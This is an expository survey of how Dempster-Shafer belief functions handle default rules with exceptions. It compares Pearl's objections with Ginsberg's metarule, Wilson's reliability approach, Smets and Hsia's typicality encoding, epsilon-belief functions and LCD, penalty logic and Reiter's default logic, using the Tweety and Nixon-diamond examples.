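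The second step is wrong because it reuses evidence that the first step has already combined. In the first row, the belief that "a₂ and b" is false is 0.99, of which 0.90 is the mass on "a₁ and b". That mass excludes "a₂ and b" only because the frame treats the two as rival possibilities. The second step therefore counts evidence for b as evidence against b, then combines it with the same evidence for b as if the two were independent. Deutsch-McLeish criticizes Pearl for combining dependent evidence, which this step also does.

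She also claims that the result agrees with probability theory when b has a substantial prior. With a prior of 1/2 and both shortfalls at 0.1, her formula gives b a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.18. But the corresponding formula also gives not-b 0.18, and rescaling the two to add up to 1 makes each 0.5. This is far from 0.08 and close to the 0.47 from direct use of Dempster's rule. An even split also seems right for two unrelated rules of equal strength. We shouldn't conclude that Dick, the Quaker and Republican, is probably not a pacifist just because the Republican rule happens to be phrased in the negative.

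### Giving the narrower class priority

Matthew Ginsberg had a simpler solution for subclasses. In *Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (1984), he labelled the links in a network of concepts with ranges of acceptable probabilities and combined the ranges. Deutsch-McLeish reports that Ginsberg added a metarule, a rule about when to use other rules, under which a rule is not applied to a class if a corresponding rule for a subclass covers the case. For Tweety, we discard "birds normally fly" before combining anything, and the penguin rule alone gives flying a belief of 0 and a plausibility of ε1.

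With the metarule, the fact that penguins are birds now matters, because we use it to decide which rule to discard. The metarule also lets penguins inherit wings from birds as long as there is no rule about penguins' wings, which System Z could not do. It does not resolve Dick's case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Like Grosof's similar principle for Triton station wagons, the metarule is an addition to the underlying theory. Pearl doubts that a theory can adequately account for evidence if it needs such special protection, especially when nobody can tell in advance where the protection will be needed.

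Wilson builds the priority into the probabilities. In his version of the encoding, each rule has some chance of being reliable in the case at hand. The usual assumption treats the two rules alike, so a conflict lowers the reliability of both, as it did for Zadeh's doctors after discounting. Wilson instead keeps the reliability of the penguin rule at 1 − ε1, on the grounds that learning a rule about birds in general should not change it, and lets the bird rule apply only if the penguin rule fails:

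Bel(not fly) = 1 − ε1

Bel(fly) = ε1(1 − ε2)

For shortfalls of 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099. The figures remain sensible however reliable the rule about birds becomes. But the modeller has to notice that penguins are a subclass of birds and choose the assumption accordingly, because the calculation does not derive the preference from the rules.

Smets and Hsia keep Dempster's rule but split "birds normally fly" into a rule without exceptions, "typical birds fly", and a mass of 0.9 on "if this is a bird, it is a typical bird". They then add that penguins are not typical birds and that typical penguins don't fly, with a mass of 0.95 on being a typical penguin. Learning that Tweety is a penguin cancels the belief that she is a typical bird, and the belief that she doesn't fly is 0.95.

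Because these are plain conditionals, their contrapositives also hold. Before we know anything about Tweety, the mass of 0.9 on typicality gives a belief of 0.9 that she is not a penguin. Smets and Hsia admit that this might be a reason to reject the formulation. Pearl raises it as an objection to a similar proposal by Smets. Suppose things that look like penguins normally are penguins, and Tim looks like one. If this rule has strength 0.9, combining the mass of 0.9 on "penguin" with the mass of 0.9 on "not a penguin" gives each a belief of 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47. We can no longer conclude that Tim is a penguin, and the belief that he doesn't fly is only 0.45.

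Smets and Hsia's other version avoids the backward inferences by separating being a bird from *learning* that something is a bird. Only the learning supports "typical bird", so there is no longer any belief about penguins before someone mentions one. If we learn that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, the belief that she doesn't fly is still 0.95, and learning that something can't fly gives no information about whether it is a bird. However, every rule that should work in one direction only needs an extra variable, which Smets and Hsia acknowledge makes the network cumbersome. Both versions also need an explicit statement that penguins are untypical birds, because this doesn't follow from "penguins are birds" and "penguins normally do not fly". In epsilon semantics, those two rules are enough.

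Pearl traces the difference to a distinction between general knowledge and evidence about a particular case. "Tweety is not both a penguin and a non-bird" is a fact about Tweety, and it adds nothing once we know that she is a penguin and a bird. "All penguins are birds" is general knowledge, which restricts the probability distributions we may use. Probability theory can express either. If we condition on the fact about Tweety and leave out the general rule, the probability that she flies can be anything from 0 to 1, so probability theory does no better than belief functions. The usual encoding of rules as belief functions can treat them only as evidence, because it turns everything into mass functions for Dempster's rule to combine.

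Shafer objected to the distinction, and Pearl answered with an example. If all the blocks on a table happen to be green, it doesn't follow that a blue block would have been green had it been on the table. But if a shop paints all its boxes green, a blue box would have been green had the shop painted it. Pearl takes people's agreement about such cases as evidence that they store general tendencies differently from observed facts.

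Belief functions could preserve the distinction if each rule restricted a *family* of belief functions, just as a rule in epsilon semantics restricts a family of probability distributions. Pearl raised this possibility in 1990, but warned that it would mean giving up the convenience of combining rules with Dempster's rule. Dubois and Prade then tried it with a limited set of belief functions and found that the rules behaved better. Pearl called their results "very encouraging", but wondered whether the computations would become too cumbersome.

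## Belief functions with masses close to 0 and 1

The default "if A, normally B" can restrict a family of belief functions if we read it as requiring belief in B, given A, to be close to 1. Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (2013) built a counterpart of epsilon semantics on this reading in their 1995 paper *Belief functions and default reasoning*. They wanted to avoid numerical strengths for rules because the source of such numbers is often unclear. Their approach recovers several existing logics of defaults and leads to a new one, LCD, in which Dempster's rule gives the expected answer in the Tweety example.

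### Accepting a default in the limit

In an epsilon-belief function, every mass is close to 0 or close to 1. Since the masses sum to 1, one focal element has nearly all the mass. The other masses are variables that shrink towards 0, possibly at different speeds. A default "if A, normally B" holds when Bel(B | A) approaches 1 as these masses shrink.

By the formula for Dempster conditioning,

Bel(B | A) = 1 − Pl(A and not-B) / Pl(A)

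so the default holds exactly when Pl(A and not-B) becomes negligible compared with Pl(A and B). We can say that x is of larger order than y if y/x approaches 0. The plausibility of A is at least that of its most plausible world and at most the sum over all its worlds, so it has the same order as the plausibility of that one world. To test a default, we therefore only need to check whether B is true in all the most plausible worlds where A is true.

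A set of defaults then entails another default if every epsilon-belief function that satisfies the set also satisfies that default. Benferhat and colleagues prove that this entailment is exactly System P. Adams's distributions are a special case of epsilon-belief functions, so any default entailed here is also entailed in his logic. Conversely, each epsilon-belief function ranks worlds by the order of their plausibility, and any such ranking satisfies the rules of System P.

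Friedman and Halpern found that belief functions in general do not obey those rules, because several small exceptions can together outweigh the normal case. This can't happen when the masses approach 0 or 1, because a fixed number of quantities of one order cannot add up to a quantity of a larger order. In the hundred-ticket lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" does not count as a default, because 0.99 is fixed and does not approach 1. Reasoning by cases also works as the strengths of the rules approach 1. Pearl's five rules about religion and pork gave a belief of only 0.058 at the strengths he chose, but if all five had strength 0.99, the belief would be 0.95, and it would approach 1 with stronger rules.

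### The least committed belief function

System P does not let us infer that red birds fly, so Benferhat and colleagues look for good reasons to consider fewer belief functions. Their first reason is the principle of least commitment, which is to represent a piece of information by the belief function that gives every proposition the highest plausibility compatible with that information.

For the penguin rules, the construction starts by putting nearly all the mass, say 0.9, on the set of worlds where all three rules hold as plain conditionals. The remaining 0.1 goes to the whole frame. Birds now normally fly, but no world in the first set contains a penguin. Flying and flightless penguins are therefore equally plausible, at 0.1, and the two penguin rules fail. The next step moves most of the 0.1, say 0.09, to the worlds where those two rules hold. Flightless penguins keep their plausibility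 of 0.1, while the plausibility of flying penguins drops to 0.01. The belief that a penguin doesn't fly is then 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9, and all three defaults hold.

This procedure gives the same conclusions as System Z for any consistent set of defaults. Pearl based System Z on the idea of a set of rules tolerating a rule, and Benferhat and colleagues consider it a matter of opinion whether tolerance or least commitment is the more natural starting point. The focal elements are nested, so the plausibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the plausibilities of A and B. This property defines possibility theory, in which an equivalent treatment of defaults already existed.

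The construction also has System Z's main weakness. If we add "birds normally have wings", the first step satisfies it, but the second ignores it. Winged and wingless penguins then both have a plausibility of 0.1, so the belief that a penguin has wings is 0.

### One mass function per rule

LCD, short for "least commitment plus Dempster's rule", returns to the encoding that Pearl criticised, with a separate mass function on "not-A or B" for each rule. The difference is in how LCD chooses the shortfalls, for which it has two requirements:

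- After combination, every default in the set must hold.
- Otherwise, each shortfall should be as large as possible, so that no rule commits us to more than it has to. Where nothing makes one shortfall larger than another, they have the same order.

If the plain conditionals can all be true together, there is no conflict before we learn any facts. The plausibility of a world is then the product of the shortfalls of the rules it breaks. Let ε1 again be the shortfall of the rule that penguins don't fly, and ε2 the shortfall of the rule that birds fly. "Penguins are birds" is now a default too, with its own shortfall ε3.

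| Kind of penguin | Rules broken | Plausibility | With ε2 = 0.1 and ε1 = ε3 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird, doesn't fly | Birds fly | ε2 | 0.1 |
| A bird, flies | Penguins do not fly | ε1 | 0.01 |
| Not a bird, doesn't fly | Penguins are birds | ε3 | 0.01 |
| Not a bird, flies | Both penguin rules | ε1ε3 | 0.0001 |

For birds to fly normally, ε2 only has to be small. For penguins not to fly, the more plausible kind of flightless penguin must be of larger order than the more plausible kind of flying penguin:

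max(ε2, ε3) must be of larger order than ε1

For penguins to be birds, the same comparison between penguins that are birds and penguins that are not gives

max(ε1, ε2) must be of larger order than ε3

So ε1 must be smaller than at least one of ε2 and ε3, and ε3 must be smaller than at least one of ε1 and ε2. Since ε1 and ε3 cannot each be smaller than the other, at least one of them is of smaller order than ε2, and then the other must be too. No constraint distinguishes ε1 from ε3, so the least commitment principle gives them the same order.

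The numbers in the last column respect this ordering. If we learn that Tweety is a penguin and a bird, Dempster's rule gives

Bel(fly) = 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.109 ≈ 0.083

Bel(not fly) = 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.109 ≈ 0.91

If we learn only that she is a penguin, the figures are 0.076 and 0.92. They approach 0 and 1 as the shortfalls shrink.

### How much of Pearl's criticism this answers

Pearl used these same formulas to discredit the encoding. His calculation gave absurd results when the bird rule was much more reliable than the penguin rule, a combination of shortfalls that LCD does not permit. Deutsch-McLeish had already proposed such an ordering, ε1 = ε2², but on mistaken grounds. LCD derives the ordering from the rules.

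"Penguins are birds" now matters because it helps determine the ordering. Without it, a penguin that isn't a bird would break no rule by staying on the ground, so nothing would require ε1 to be smaller than ε2. With both at 0.1, belief that Tweety flies and belief that she doesn't are 0.47 each, and LCD yields no conclusion, as in Dick's case. If we replace the rule with its converse, "birds are penguins", the penguin rule gets the larger shortfall. With ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.01, belief that Tweety flies is 0.91. Pearl had objected that reversing the subclass relation would make no difference to belief functions, but in LCD it reverses the conclusion.

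LCD also handles the case of Tim, who looks like a penguin. Earlier, a mass of 0.9 on "penguin" cancelled a mass of 0.9 on "not a penguin". LCD requires the rule "things that look like penguins normally are penguins" to hold, so that rule's shortfall must be of smaller order than ε2. With a shortfall of 0.01, the belief that Tim is a penguin is 0.92.

A drawback of LCD is that the strength of a rule no longer reflects the evidence for it. When we add "penguins are birds" to the other two rules, the rule that penguins don't fly becomes much stronger relative to the rule that birds fly, even though we have no new observations of penguins. LCD also cannot use counts of how many penguins and birds fly. Putting such counts directly into Dempster's rule can still produce the absurd results Pearl pointed out, whereas conditional probability can use the counts unchanged.

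LCD's use of Dempster's rule is also hard to reconcile with Smets and Hsia's argument that the rule does not apply to Tweety because penguins and birds are not distinct pieces of evidence. Smets was an author of both papers. The justification given for LCD is that we can imagine each default coming from a separate source. But a source's reliability would then not depend on what the other sources report, whereas each shortfall in LCD depends on the whole set of defaults. In effect, the choice of shortfalls compensates for the dependence between the defaults.

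Pearl's other complaints mostly still apply, because LCD uses plain conditionals, which can be chained and contraposed. Given "if the sprinkler was on, the ground is wet" and "if the ground is wet, it rained", LCD concludes that if the sprinkler was on, it normally rained, since it rained in every world where the sprinkler was on and neither rule is broken. LCD also still concludes that Joe, who is fat, is unintelligent. He breaks no rule if he is unpopular and unintelligent, but must break one if he is intelligent. Both conclusions are as firm as any default can be, since the beliefs in them approach 1, whereas Pearl's figures were 0.81.

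### Inheritance, ambiguity and repeated rules

LCD does better than System Z on the properties that penguins should share with other birds. A flightless penguin without wings breaks both "birds have wings" and "birds fly", so its plausibility is the product of two shortfalls, which is of smaller order than ε2. Penguins therefore normally have wings. If "birds have wings" has a shortfall of 0.1, a penguin known to be a bird has wings to degree 0.9, because the conflict over flying does not affect the mass on wings. Red birds also fly, since a red bird that flies breaks no rule.

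Oscar, the penguin with metal wings, violates the penguin rule if he flies, and the rules about birds and metal wings if he doesn't. Deciding whether he flies requires comparing ε1 with the product of two larger shortfalls, but the constraints don't determine whether ε1 or the product is larger. LCD therefore leaves open whether Oscar flies, whereas System Z implies that he doesn't.

Repeating a rule makes no difference. Suppose someone lists "Quakers are normally pacifists" twice and "Republicans are normally not pacifists" once. A Quaker who isn't a pacifist breaks both copies, so the constraints involve only the product of the copies' shortfalls from 1, and least commitment gives this product the same order as the Republican rule's shortfall. For example, the two copies might have shortfalls of 0.1 each and the Republican rule 0.01. The copies' two independent supports of 0.9 then combine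 to 0.99, which equals the Republican rule's support, so whether Dick is a pacifist remains undecided.

Two *different* rules do add up, however. Suppose ecologists are also normally pacifists, and Dick is an ecologist as well as a Quaker and a Republican. All three shortfalls now have the same order, say 0.1. Dick breaks one rule if he is a pacifist and two if he isn't, so the belief that he is a pacifist is 0.91 and the belief that he isn't is 0.083, as for Tweety. Benferhat and colleagues admit that one may prefer to draw no conclusion here. Concluding that Dick is a pacifist is reasonable if Quakers and ecologists have separate reasons for pacifism, as Dempster's rule always assumes, but unreasonable if both groups merely attract the same sort of person.

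LCD also lacks rational monotonicity, which System Z has. System Z puts all worlds in a single order, while LCD leaves some pairs unranked, including worlds where Oscar flies and worlds where he doesn't. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) quotes LCD's designers, who took the lack of rational monotonicity as a sign that the property "does not necessarily apply to all situations".

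### Choosing the shortfalls in advance

We can fix a pattern for the shortfalls beforehand instead of deriving them from constraints. We still combine the belief functions by Dempster's rule, and different patterns give different logics from the literature. Each pattern below starts from the layers into which System Z sorts the rules, with "birds fly" in the first layer and the two penguin rules in the second.

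In penalty logic, rules in the first layer have a shortfall of ε, those in the second have ε², and so on. A world's plausibility is ε raised to its total penalty. For the penguin rules, these penalties are the same as under maximum entropy.

Lexicographic entailment gives all rules in a layer the same shortfall, which is of smaller order than the product of all the shortfalls in earlier layers. Breaking one rule in the second layer is therefore worse than breaking every rule in the first. Under penalty logic, breaking three rules in the first layer is worse than breaking one in the second. So if Oscar also had a jet pack, and things with jet packs normally fly, penalty logic would imply that he flies, but lexicographic entailment would not.

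Gerhard Brewka's preferred subtheories keep this priority between layers but make the shortfalls within a layer incomparable. Satisfying more rules is therefore not enough for one world to outrank another; in the highest layer where they differ, it must satisfy every rule the other satisfies and at least one more.

The table applies each system's definition to the cases above. A dash means that no conclusion follows.

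| System | Red birds | Penguins' wings | Oscar | Quaker, Republican and ecologist | Quaker rule listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | – | – | – | – | – |
| System Z | fly | – | doesn't fly | – | – |
| Penalty logic | fly | have them | – | pacifist | pacifist |
| Lexicographic | fly | have them | doesn't fly | pacifist | pacifist |
| Preferred subtheories | fly | have them | doesn't fly | – | – |
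| LCD | fly | have them | – | pacifist | – |

LCD is neither stronger nor weaker than System Z or any of the three logics with fixed patterns. In a longer paper, Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (2000) add possibilistic logic and Hector Geffner's conditional entailment to the list of systems that epsilon-belief functions can represent. So a belief function can express almost any policy on defaults, and the differences between these logics become differences in how fast each shortfall should shrink. The theory of belief functions therefore does not itself favour one of these policies. Least commitment leads to System Z when one belief function represents all the rules together, and to LCD when each rule has its own belief function.

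### Penalties as logarithms of plausibility

The connection with penalty logic holds for ordinary numbers too. In penalty logic, which Gadi Pinkas introduced in 1991, each sentence in a knowledge base has a price, and a world costs the sum of the prices of the sentences that are false in it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex, in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, turn a price of α into a mass function with 1 − e^(−α) on the sentence and e^(−α) on the frame. If we combine these functions by Dempster's rule without rescaling, the plausibilities multiply while the prices add, and so

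cost of a world = −ln Pl(world)

A sentence whose mass falls short of 1 by 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3, and one whose mass falls short by 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6. In the earlier table, the world with the flightless penguin has a total penalty of 2.3, the world with the flying penguin 4.6, and the world with the flying penguin that isn't a bird 9.2. A sentence with a mass of 1 has an infinite penalty, so any world that violates it is impossible. A program that finds the world with the lowest total penalty therefore finds the most plausible one.

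The match is only approximate for sentences, which cover many worlds. Penalty logic gives a sentence the lowest total penalty among its worlds. The plausibility of a sentence can be higher than that of any of its worlds, because different focal elements may overlap it in different worlds. For example, "Tweety is a penguin and doesn't fly" has a plausibility of 0.109, while its most plausible world has 0.1. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues show that total penalties and plausibilities agree in order of magnitude as the shortfalls shrink.

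The penalties might also be interpreted in terms of faulty sources. If each sentence comes from a separate source, and a sentence with penalty α has a source that is faulty with probability e^(−α), then the world with the lowest total penalty is the one that requires the most probable set of faults. This explains where the numbers could come from, but it again requires the sources to be independent.

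### Default logic as a limit

Wilson lets the reliability of rules approach 1 without fixing the order of the shortfalls, and arrives at Raymond Reiter's default logic, in which a rule has the form "if we know A, conclude C, as long as B is consistent with what we know". Applying as many rules as possible without contradiction produces an extension, a set of conclusions that one could reasonably hold together. There may be several extensions, and the example of Dick has two, one where he is a pacifist and one where he isn't.

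In Wilson's version, the belief that Dick is a pacifist follows the same formula as Pearl's penguin calculation, so it depends on how far each rule's reliability falls short of 1 relative to the other's. If the reliability of the Quaker rule approaches 1 much faster than that of the Republican rule, belief in pacifism approaches 1, and in the opposite case it approaches 0. Each limit corresponds to one of Dick's extensions, and Wilson proves a general form of this correspondence. For rules whose consistency condition is the same as their conclusion, as in "birds fly, as long as it is consistent that they do", Reiter's extensions are exactly the sets of sentences whose belief can approach 1 while all other beliefs approach 0. For rules with other consistency conditions, these sets are the extensions of a modified default logic due to Witold Łukaszewicz, which, unlike Reiter's, guarantees that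 every set of rules has at least one extension.

If neither rule has priority, the Tweety example also has two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. Wilson assumes that the rule about birds cannot affect the reliability of the rule about penguins, which leaves only the extension in which she does not fly. LCD also removes the extension in which she flies, by constraining the speeds at which the shortfalls shrink, and needs no separate instruction about which class is narrower. Wilson's rules, however, work in only one direction, so they imply nothing about Joe's intelligence.

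Wilson's method can also mix defaults with numerical rules. One first finds the extensions, then adds the numerical rules to get a belief function for each. If pacifists oppose a bill with strength 0.8, the belief that Dick opposes it is 0.8 in one extension and 0 in the other. Wilson proposes reporting both the minimum, which is very cautious, and the maximum, which is the strongest support that any acceptable set of defaults gives the conclusion.

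Smets and Hsia also take a limit, but theirs is simpler. In their network, birds are typical with weight x and penguins are typical with weight y. If both weights are exactly 1, learning that Tweety is a penguin contradicts the certainty that she is a typical bird, and Dempster's rule gives no result. For any weights below 1, the degree of belief that a bird flies is x, and the degree of belief that a penguin does not fly is y. Both approach 1 as the weights do, regardless of the weights' relative speeds, because the modeller has stated that penguins are not typical birds. Adding exceptions also leaves the existing weights unchanged. To add super-penguins, imaginary penguins that can fly, Smets and Hsia only introduce a third kind of typicality with weight 0.99 (a super-penguin may have a broken wing). In LCD, by contrast, a new rule can change the relative strengths of the existing rules.

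### Belief functions from conditionals

Belief functions also arise as probabilities of conditionals. Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, consider conditionals "if A, then B" that are true at a world when B holds in all the A-worlds closest to it. "Closest" can mean most similar or most normal, and the class includes the preferential conditionals that logicians use for defaults. They show that, for a fixed A, the probability of "if A, then B" is a belief function of B. The mass of a set of A-worlds is the total probability of the worlds whose closest A-worlds form that set.

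For example, suppose that worlds with a total probability of 0.7 have only flightless penguins among their closest penguin-worlds, and the other worlds, with probability 0.3, have flying and flightless ones equally close. Then "if Tweety is a penguin, she doesn't fly" has probability 0.7, and "if Tweety is a penguin, she flies" has probability 0. The other 0.3 is mass on the pair {flies, doesn't fly}. This differs from Dempster conditioning, which discards the mass on worlds without penguins. Discarding that mass caused the trouble in Deutsch-McLeish's model, where most of it lay on other flying birds. Moving the mass to the nearest penguin-worlds avoids rescaling but requires specifying which worlds are nearest. A set of defaults alone doesn't determine this or how fast each shortfall shrinks.

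Manes (2026), in *Updating Uncertain Evidence*, generalizes Dempster conditioning. The thesis starts from a model that combines belief functions with a topological account of evidence. In this model, a person may hold partial and contradictory pieces of evidence and have more or less demanding standards for what justifies a belief. Manes adds a procedure for learning a new fact with certainty and gives polynomial-time algorithms for it. Under suitable standards, the procedure reduces to Dempster conditioning, and under others to the conditional beliefs of the topological account. It updates on facts, such as that Tweety is a penguin, and has no separate treatment of rules with exceptions.
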